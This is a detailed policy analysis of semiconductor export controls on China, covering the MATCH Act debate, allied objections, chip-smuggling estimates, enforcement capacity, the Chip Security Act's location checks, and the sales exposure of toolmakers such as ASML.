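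### The sponsors' case

The bill's supporters cite both security and fairness. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" and would probably be unable to for years (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). His claim is too strong for etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk puts Chinese technology at or near the level advanced chips require. It is more plausible for lithography.

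In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Republican senator Pete Ricketts described existing controls as a patchwork that China "easily bypasses using front companies". Industry sources' comments to CSIS about shell companies support his claim. They also suggest that naming more companies would not be enough, and that the bill's bans covering all of China are more important.

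Ricketts also complained that weaker allied rules put "American companies last". American toolmakers gave up sales and servicing work in 2022, assuming allied companies would soon do the same. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that gaps between American and allied controls had let China buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools. He added, according to the Office of Representative Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, that chipmaking equipment is the largest Dutch export to China, the second largest Japanese export and the third largest American export. This ranking shows why the allies are reluctant, but also that American firms still sell a great deal of equipment to China.

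### The Dutch, European and ASML objections

The Dutch government objects to the bill mainly because it holds that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies export. Foreign trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma and prime minister Rob Jetten promised to do "everything in their power" to have the bill scrapped, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). In November members of the Dutch parliament backed the government, and some called for protective measures at European level, 快科技 reported.

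ChinaTalk replies that the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted American authority in this field, because they let the United States use the foreign direct product rule to stop their tools from being diverted through other countries. This precedent is limited, because applying American law to a Dutch machine in Singapore helps the Dutch government enforce its own policy. Applying it to a machine leaving the Netherlands would override that policy, and BIS deliberately avoided this in 2024.

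Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said in early December that allies must settle export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed unilaterally. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, also cites a senior European official who said the White House had answered the EU's complaints by calling the MATCH Act an initiative of Congress.

The bill's sponsors can answer that it begins with diplomacy and that talks with the Dutch and Japanese have gone on for years. The allies could also choose their own legal means, since the bill accepts any controls "having the same practical effect". But they could negotiate little else, because the bill fixes the date and most of the result.

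The original 150-day deadline was also unrealistic. After the understanding of January 2023, Japan took about six months to put its controls into force and the Netherlands about seven, so both would have missed the deadline even with an agreement already in place. Counting from the American rules of October 2022, Japan took 289 days and the Netherlands 329, so only Japan would have met the committee's longest timetable of 300 days.

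This time the legal work would be harder, because the bill asks for restrictions on particular plants as well as tools, and Dutch export control law has no blacklist. The Netherlands could try to get the same effect by refusing individual licences, but only for items that already need one. American control would probably extend automatically to other items, even if the Dutch government wanted to cooperate.

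ASML argues that a ban would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese tools. The company has an interest in opposing a ban, with up to $9 billion in sales at risk according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), but the argument does not depend on its motives. A Chinese plant that can no longer maintain its foreign machines has a strong reason to buy local ones, and Chinese toolmakers would learn from the extra orders. This could happen quickly in etching and deposition, but Chinese lithography machines are much further behind, so ASML's warning is weakest for its own main product. China was also trying to replace foreign equipment before the bill existed.

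The allies could also refuse to comply. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments ordered their companies to carry on, and the United States withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act is less provocative, because the allies have had years of warning and stand to lose money, not energy security. It also considers the bill minor compared with other recent disputes, such as American threats to annex Greenland. But those disputes may also make European governments less willing to give way again.

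The pipeline case shows that much depends on how the United States would respond if an ally resisted. To enforce the bill against ASML, it might have to fine the company or cut off its American parts, which would also threaten the supply of machines to chip plants in the United States and Taiwan. ChinaTalk expects the administration to do little more than the minimum.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

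Reports from early December disagree about the bill's chances. 葉 wrote on 5 December that Congress was trying to add it to the defence bill and expected to hold the final vote before the end-of-year recess. 葉 gives the allies' deadline as 150 days, as in the original House bill, so negotiators may have dropped the longer House deadline.

Three days later IO+ reported that the bill might slip to 2027. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said it was too broad and might not go into the defence bill unless negotiators amended it in time. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for further restrictions on chip technology. Sjoerdsma was about to fly to Washington for talks on 9 and 10 December to try to stop the bill.

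The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it has not passed the bill by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

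## Enforcement without a common regime

Governments lost little enforcement by controlling chips and tools outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has never had inspectors or penalties. Even if its members had added AI chips and immersion DUV machines to its control list, each government would still have issued licences, searched cargo and prosecuted smugglers on its own.

A common entry would mainly have added information about refusals. A Japanese official considering a Chinese order might have learned that the Dutch had turned down the same buyer. But Russia would have learned this too, which would have discouraged members from putting anything sensitive in their refusal notices.

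To enforce export controls, a government needs legal power over unlisted goods, particular buyers and the work its nationals do abroad. It also needs staff to check what happens after a sale, and penalties that deter violations. Governments need to share information with each other and avoid undercutting each other's licensing decisions. The evidence so far suggests that differences between allies' rules explain much of the leakage of chipmaking tools. For AI chips, the main problem is weak enforcement, both in the United States and in the countries the chips pass through.

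### Legal powers in five jurisdictions

The table is based mainly on a comparison that CSIS published in early 2025.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add items to its own list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict named buyers | Broad blacklist | Only through sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Narrower than the American power | Narrower than the American power |
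| Catch-all for unlisted goods | Weapons, military uses and advanced chip production in China | Weapons and military uses, possibly more under EU law | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
| Restrict nationals' services abroad | Weapons and advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Same, plus a law on industrial secrets | Same, plus separate rules on helping China's chip industry |
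| Control foreign-made goods | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

The differences between US and allied controls matter most for ordinary equipment, which South Korean, Dutch and Japanese firms can usually sell to advanced Chinese chip plants without a licence. The gap in controls on services remains because no ally in the comparison has adopted the US Bureau of Industry and Security's view that helping such a plant can amount to supporting weapons programmes.

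South Korea and Taiwan partly make up for this with other laws. According to an American industry association that CSIS quotes, South Korea has used its industrial technology law "on numerous occasions" to stop firms from transferring technology to mainland China, even when the transfers had no link to weapons. The law protects Korean companies' competitiveness, so it probably would not stop a Korean engineer from maintaining a Japanese machine in Shanghai. Taiwan restricts its citizens and firms from supporting the Chinese chip industry.

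As of early 2025, no ally had publicly put Chinese AI or chip companies on an end-user list. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list that June. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that the Netherlands and Japan restrict some tools according to the buyer. They presumably do so when they decide individual licence applications.

Without an equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, a government can also lose control when a company moves production abroad. CSIS gives the example of Japan, which in 2019 began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea.

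### China's purchases of chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools should be easier to police than chips. They are large, they need regular maintenance, and five companies make an estimated 80 to 85 per cent of them: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. The House Select Committee obtained sales data from all five for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Over that period, their combined sales to China rose by 66 per cent, from about $23 billion to $38 billion, and China's share of their worldwide revenue rose from about a quarter to 39 per cent.

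American chip-equipment makers depended on China about as much as ASML and Tokyo Electron did. In 2024 China accounted for 44 per cent of sales at Tokyo Electron, 42 per cent at Lam, 41 per cent at KLA and 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to TrendForce (2025).

These totals do not measure evasion, because the controls allowed most sales of equipment for older chips. Some of the increase was stockpiling. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that tool imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023. Most of these imports came from the Netherlands and Japan, which had announced their controls but had barely begun to apply them.

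Sales to companies already on an American restricted list when they bought the tools are more revealing. The committee counted sales to companies on the export blacklist, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a Treasury list that limits investment, and to their known affiliates. The 2022 figures below are calculated from the percentage changes the committee reports.

| Sales to restricted Chinese companies | 2022 | 2024 |
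| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | About $1.8 billion | $786 million |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | Under $1.4 billion | $4.21 billion |

American sales fell by more than half while Dutch and Japanese sales at least tripled, which is the best evidence that differing rules weakened the controls. The committee did not allege that any of the sales were illegal. Part of the increase came from Washington restricting more companies during the period, which added their existing orders to the total.

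The figures also overstate how far foreign tools replaced American ones. ASML accounted for $2.98 billion of the 2024 total, but its main business is lithography, where American firms do not compete with it. Tokyo Electron does compete with them directly, but its sales to restricted companies were smaller, at $1.23 billion, and some of those customers would have bought from it anyway.

Another weakness is the technical limit that determines which machines are controlled. Once the Dutch controls of 2023 took effect, Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines fell to zero, but orders for the older NXT:1980i, which those controls did not cover, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Measured in units, China's share of ASML's immersion machine sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.

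Other failures did not involve allies. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one toolmaker applied for 196 American licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or returned. The committee thinks these licences very likely covered equipment for making older chips, which BIS's policy on SMIC allowed.

The United States was also slow to add companies to its blacklist. Lam's sales to companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all the companies that the United States had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that Lam shifted sales to substitute customers that were not yet listed. Dutch and Japanese rules that matched the American ones would not have prevented this, because Lam is an American company and was already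 under American law.

### Estimates of smuggled AI chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

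Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling from both the supply and demand sides. On the supply side, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total for allegations that might be false and shipments that might not have reached China, then increased it for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, though it considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

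On the demand side, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was 700,000. The final estimate combined the two sets of simulations.

Two suspected schemes account for almost 90 per cent of the 282,000. One involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia reportedly found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If either scheme turns out to be much smaller than alleged, the supply-side estimate will fall considerably.

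Earlier estimates are similar but provide little independent support. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s. It called the listings data patchy and probably unreliable. Its central estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips. ChinaTalk extended that work and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used parts of it in its resale model.

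Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion if exporters hid the servers from Malaysian customs and importers declared them in China, where selling the chips is legal. Countries' trade figures often differ for other reasons, but seldom by a factor of six. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $3 billion would buy roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents.

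C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found much smaller amounts because it counted only chips named in public records. It identified 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026.

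The shipments through India, a Wassenaar member, suggest that membership does not guarantee effective checks on goods in transit. American law already covered these chips wherever they went, so matching allied rules would not have closed a legal gap.

### Prosecutions and penalties

In the largest case, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged a Supermicro co-founder and two others over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself, Fortune (2026) reported. The indictment specifies $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI. The defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to deceive auditors, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

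BIS has also obtained large settlements from established companies. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), testimony by the bureau's enforcement chief, lists $252 million from Applied Materials for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a blacklisted company, and $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip design software. The United States can also penalize an ally's firm without a common regime. Bosch, a German company, agreed to $36 million in penalties over goods and software diverted to a blacklisted company.

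Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, testified in *FY27 BIS Budget* that total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. A few settlements can change this total a great deal, so it is a poor measure of how much smuggling the bureau stops.

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters told Congress that this is too low to deter smugglers, and a rough calculation supports him. Epoch AI puts black-market prices at up to twice the manufacturer's, so a smuggler who buys $10 million of servers might make $10 million. The fine could reach $20 million, but if the authorities punished only a quarter of deals, it would average $5 million across all of them. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American courts can reach.

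Malaysia and Taiwan, which do not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, have seized some servers, but the quantities are tiny compared with the estimates. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at the airport, falsely declared as computer components. Wondrasek's *Nvidia Chip Smuggling and the Taiwan-China Semiconductor Crackdown* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors searched nine sites in June 2026 and seized roughly fifty servers before they could leave the island.

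### BIS's staff and budget

BIS has to enforce rules that apply worldwide with a small staff. Its enforcement unit had a budget of $87 million in the 2025 fiscal year and $122 million in 2026, so the Applied Materials settlement alone was worth twice a year's enforcement budget. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for:

| Enforcement unit | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
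| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler told Congress that his agents had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for money, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, also describes a growing workload. Enforcement positions rose from 171 to 247 between 2013 and 2024, while positions in the licensing unit went from 217 to 218. GAO also found that BIS had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016, which makes it hard to judge whether a workforce of 669 is the right size.

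GAO found some problems that more staff would not solve. The departments of Defense, Energy and State help review licence applications, but BIS did not give them ready access to all the relevant information. Officials at those departments said BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. In an allied licensing system, governments would have to share this kind of information, which American departments do not yet fully share with one another.

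Importing countries lack information too. Malaysia, for example, had to ask Washington who was importing Nvidia chips. The November 2026 rule should give BIS more information about buyers in five countries, but *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) points out that the rule leaves open how officials will measure success.

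### The Chip Security Act and location checks

Export controls assume that somebody can verify where a chip is and who is using it after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the controls provide no way to do this. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require one.

The bill text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could choose among methods including on-site audits, statements by companies and location signals from the chips.

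To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a request that only that chip can respond to correctly, and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. With a server in Singapore, the delay could easily distinguish a chip in neighbouring Johor from one in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, whose response would take at least 26 milliseconds. Relaying the message through another computer would only add delay. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key or keep the chip offline, and a chip that stopped responding would be a reason to investigate.

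*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026). Nvidia did not comment.

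Nvidia has publicly objected to "kill switches" and "backdoors". The bill's supporters reply that its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch or geofencing, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. The bill would therefore help officials find a smuggled chip without requiring a way to disable it.

The effectiveness of the Chip Security Act depends heavily on which verification method the Commerce Department chooses. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. An operator who knows the date can bring chips back for the count or, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did, put out dummies. Location signals are harder to fake and need fewer inspectors, but they would do little about chips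 already sold unless Nvidia could add the function through a software update and owners had to install it.

A more ambitious idea is to build meters into chips to record how much computing they do, which would help to police rented computing power. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into use in sufficient numbers.

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar for at least 18 months sales to China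 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200.

### Which remedies need allied agreement

The United States could adopt most remedies for chip smuggling on its own, but most remedies for the gaps in controls on chipmaking tools depend on the Netherlands and Japan.

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Allied or host-country agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location checks on AI chips | Smuggling after a legal sale | Not needed to require them, but needed to inspect a suspect site |
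| More BIS staff and higher fines | Weak American policing | Needed only for officials posted abroad |
| Bans covering all of China instead of named firms | Shell companies and newly founded substitutes | Needed for Dutch and Japanese tools |
| Limits on servicing and on nationals' work | Foreign support for advanced Chinese plants | Needed, unless Washington claims authority over allied firms |
| Shared refusals or joint licensing | One government approving what another refuses | Needed |

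The House Select Committee recommends joint enforcement with allies and location tracking for chipmaking machines. Tracking would show whether a machine sold to make 28 nanometre chips had moved to another plant. Inspectors or service engineers would have to notice if the original plant started using it to make 7 nanometre chips, since the machine's location would not change.

In the weaker form of joint licensing, governments would tell one another about refusals and consult before approving a similar sale, as EU members already do. This would restore most of what a Wassenaar entry would have provided, without sending refusal notices to Russia. It would also take little work, since the Dutch tool controls involve few applications.

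In the strong form, each government could block the others' sales, as in CoCom. That would prevent undercutting, but it would give the United States a veto over ASML's exports and the Netherlands a veto over Lam's. Neither government has shown interest in accepting this. Even the weak form would achieve little for equipment that only one government controls, because Japanese officials, for example, cannot refuse a licence for a tool that Japan does not control.

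## How the costs fall on the allies

Joint licensing would stop one government from approving a sale that another had refused. But a country's toolmakers earn more if they can keep selling while those in other countries cannot, which makes restrictions hard to agree on and maintain. Up to 2024, all the large toolmakers, including the American ones, increased their sales to China despite the controls. Chinese retaliation and stronger Chinese competitors may cost the allies more in the long run, and the US government has offered them little in return.

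### The bargaining problem as a game

Suppose countries A and B each sell China $10 billion of similar chipmaking tools a year. If only one stops, the other picks up $6 billion of the abandoned orders and China goes without the rest. Each government considers it worth $14 billion a year to its security if both stop, but only $2 billion if one does, because China still gets most of the tools. Adding sales and security together gives these payoffs in billions of dollars:

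| | B restricts | B sells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restricts** | A 14, B 14 | A 2, B 18 |
| **A sells** | A 18, B 2 | A 10, B 10 |

Both governments do better if both restrict than if both sell. But whatever A does, B does better by selling: it gets 18 instead of 14 if A restricts, and 10 instead of 2 if A sells. The same is true for A, so without an agreement both sell. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. By restricting first, in October 2022, the United States risked the payoff of 2 that A gets when it restricts and B sells.

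The example fits Tokyo Electron well because it competes directly with American companies, but it fits ASML less well. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so selling would preserve its own sales without adding any American ones. B would then get only $12 billion by selling and $14 billion by restricting, so it would restrict voluntarily. Dutch reluctance therefore suggests that the Netherlands sees a smaller security gain than the United States does, or expects costs that the example leaves out. If B valued joint restrictions at $8 billion instead of $14 billion, it would prefer that both countries sold, and A could not persuade it to restrict just by promising to keep its own restrictions.

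Governments make this choice year after year, so A could also promise to restrict only as long as B does. That works best if each can see what the other is licensing, but most licensing decisions are secret.

### How threats and exemptions change the payoffs

Now suppose A has already restricted its sales and threatens to punish B's companies under A's own law. The punishment would cost B $20 billion, and B thinks there is a one-in-four chance that A would carry it out. The expected cost is therefore $5 billion, which reduces the value of selling to $13 billion. Restricting is worth $14 billion, so B restricts. The threat works as long as B thinks the chance of punishment is above one in five.

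Chinese retaliation makes B harder to persuade. If retaliation costs B $3 billion, its payoff from restricting sales falls to $11 billion, and the threat works only if B thinks the chance of punishment is above 35 per cent. B then ends up $7 billion worse off than if it had kept selling, but A ends up $12 billion better off, so A could compensate B in full and still gain.

B's choice changes if A's law already blocks B's sales but exempts countries that adopt matching controls. China loses the tools whether or not B adopts its own. If A's licensing rules would cost B's companies $1 billion in paperwork and delay, B gets 13 by relying on A's controls and 14 by adopting its own. But if China retaliates only against governments that adopt controls themselves, B's payoff from adopting them falls to 11, and it prefers to rely on A's. CSIS gave a similar reason why South Korea might stay out of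 the 2023 understanding.

The December 2024 exemption was more generous to the Netherlands and Japan because it did not depend on their own rules. In the example, B could therefore resume selling and get 18. Such an exemption influences B only if B thinks A might withdraw it, and the MATCH Act would set a deadline for withdrawing it.

### What the toolmakers earn in China

China accounted for 36 to 44 per cent of sales at each of the five leading toolmakers in 2024, according to TrendForce. The share was lowest at ASML and Applied Materials and highest at Tokyo Electron.

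For ASML, the last column below multiplies total sales by China's share.

| Year | Total sales | China's share | Sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | 27% | €8.8 billion |
| 2026, forecast | €44–45 billion | About 20% | €8.8–9.0 billion |

The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and China's share for 2025 comes from CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. For 2026, ASML (2026) gave China's share in July, and Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported the latest sales forecast in October. Some reports put China's share at 41 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, but these figures cover only machine sales, not servicing, as ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* specifies.

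China's share of ASML's sales has fallen by almost half since 2024, yet ASML expects to sell about as much there in 2026 as in 2025. AI-driven demand grew so fast elsewhere that similar sales in China now make up a smaller part of the total. At the start of the year, ASML expected total sales of only €34–39 billion, which implied €6.8–7.8 billion from China. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market.

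The slowdown in China hurt Tokyo Electron more. The company cut its profit forecast for the year to March 2026, citing weaker Chinese sales and changes in customers' investment plans (Chiang and Hsiao, *Tokyo Electron revises profit outlook amid China sales slowdown and market shifts*). By December 2025 its finance director expected equipment for advanced chips to make up nearly 40 per cent of sales by fiscal 2026, enough to offset the Chinese decline (TrendForce, *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown*, 2025). Applied Materials (2026) reported record revenue of $7.91 billion for the quarter to April 2026, up 11 per cent from a year earlier.

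Nvidia's Chinese sales have been much less steady: H200 shipments brought in $2.4 billion in one quarter of 2026 and then stopped.

### Stockpiling and estimates of lost sales

ASML's quarterly figures show how unevenly Chinese customers bought:

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
| --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
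| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% |

The 2023 figures come from Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026). The third-quarter 2025 figure comes from heise online's *Lithography systems*, and the last two come from Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026).

Stockpiling explains part of the jump in 2023, because Chinese buyers had a strong reason to take delivery before the Dutch controls began that September. Caixin Global also attributes the surge to a backlog of orders that ASML had accepted but not yet filled. China's share can also rise because other customers are buying less. In 2025, for example, ASML found weak demand outside China for its older types of machine.

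The estimated loss therefore depends on the period chosen for comparison. ASML's 2026 forecast implies about €8.9 billion of sales to China, which can be set against three different baselines:

- If China had kept its 2024 share of 36 per cent, ASML would sell about €16 billion there, so it has lost about €7 billion.
- If Chinese sales had stayed at their 2024 level in euros, the loss is about €1.3 billion.
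- If China had kept the 8 per cent share of early 2023, ASML would sell only €3.6 billion there, so it has gained more than €5 billion.

The second is probably the closest to what ASML has lost since 2024, but it does not isolate the effect of the controls. In October 2025 ASML (2025) predicted that Chinese demand would be "significantly lower" in 2026 than in the two previous years, when business there had been very strong. Customers that had bought early would have needed less later even if no government had tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* attributes the lower Chinese sales of 2025 to American and Dutch export rules. The rules are at best part of the explanation, since ASML reported that its DUV sales in China that year were stronger than it had expected.

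The House Select Committee on the CCP compared the five companies' sales in 2022 and 2024. This comparison can show whether Dutch and Japanese companies gained business from restricted Chinese customers while American ones lost it, but it also can't show what any of them would have sold without controls. The committee's figures for individual ASML models are more useful because they show Chinese orders moving from controlled machines to an older, uncontrolled one. ASML may therefore have lost little more than the price difference on many of these orders.

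Forecasts of future losses need the same care. Neil Suri, an analyst at the consultancy Capstone, estimates that the MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $8 billion of Chinese revenue (Suri (2026), in *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*). This is about four-fifths of what ASML now expects to sell in China in 2026. Losing all $8 billion would reduce ASML's gross profit by about $4.5 billion, based on the gross margin of around 56 per cent that it forecasts for the year.

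Even that is too high if ASML can sell the machines elsewhere. The company told investors in October that its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not meet demand, so a machine refused to a Chinese buyer could often go to another customer. The shortage is partly in EUV machines, which China cannot buy anyway, but ASML also wants to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30 per cent in each of those years. A ban would cost it much more if AI investment slowed and left it with unsold machines.

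### Retaliation against other industries

Chinese retaliation can hurt companies that make no chipmaking tools. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes ordinary chips. CSIS attributes the decision partly to American pressure over a rule, since delayed, that would have extended the US export blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China retaliated, and the resulting supply disruption shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

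That October, ASML was preparing for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals it needs for its machines. Dassen said the company had enough materials for "the next couple of months", but that the effect on the wider industry was very hard to predict, according to The Edge Singapore.

China can also put individual companies on its export control list. In July 2026 it banned exports of dual-use items to 14 EU organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall and III-V Lab. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) attributes the ban to Russia-related EU sanctions on 14 Chinese and Hong Kong companies. The ban was therefore not a response to chip controls, but it shows how closely China can match a measure it dislikes. It also applies to foreigners who pass on dual-use items of Chinese origin, so China, like the United States, claims authority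 over goods after they are exported.

In April 2026 China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in one set of supply chain regulations. Suri thinks a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, prepared the country to respond to the MATCH Act. The Netherlands is exposed because its advanced manufacturers rely on critical imports from China, according to CSIS.

Allied buyers of chips could lose as well. China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's machines, and CSIS warns that cutting off equipment or servicing would worsen an existing shortage. Memory prices had already risen by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Higher prices would benefit South Korean and American memory makers, but European companies that build data centres or consumer electronics would mostly pay more.

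### The growth of Chinese toolmakers

In December 2025 China introduced a rule requiring chip plants to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to CSIS. SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean memory makers with plants in China, received one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines. Chinese companies make only about 1 per cent of the lithography equipment the country needs, far below the share the rule requires for equipment overall.

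ASML's executives describe Chinese competition in two ways. Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive, said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked the drive to do so, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). In the same week of October 2026, Dassen repeated the company's warning that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese competition, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

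The two statements are compatible, since chipmakers in China have little reason to buy worse local machines until foreign ones are banned. Both also suit ASML, which wants to reassure its investors and discourage Congress from imposing a ban.

Investors are nervous nonetheless. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that rumours in July of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV machines caused equipment makers' shares to fall sharply, as did CXMT's later announcement of new technology. Xiang Ligang, head of a Chinese industry alliance, told Zhang that China's lithography industry would gradually become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. A share price that moves on a rumour is weak evidence of Chinese progress, and Xiang has an interest in being optimistic, but gradual improvement over several years is plausible.

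China's domestic purchasing rule also makes it less attractive for a country to sell alone in the game described above, because Dutch and Japanese companies may lose part of the Chinese market even if their governments keep allowing sales. However, tighter controls could speed up that loss, and Chinese toolmakers that grow as a result might later compete with ASML and Tokyo Electron in other countries.

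### American and allied complaints

The American complaint is that foreign toolmakers sold to Chinese companies that their American rivals could not supply. Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025) attributes this to inconsistent rules in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The complaint is stronger against Tokyo Electron than against ASML, and American toolmakers also kept a great deal of business in China.

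The allies can complain in turn that Washington has let Nvidia sell AI chips to China while asking them to stop selling chipmaking tools there. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China in one quarter, about what ASML earns from China in an average quarter of 2026. The US government also arranged to take a share of the money through a tariff, and the Dutch and Japanese governments received none of it.

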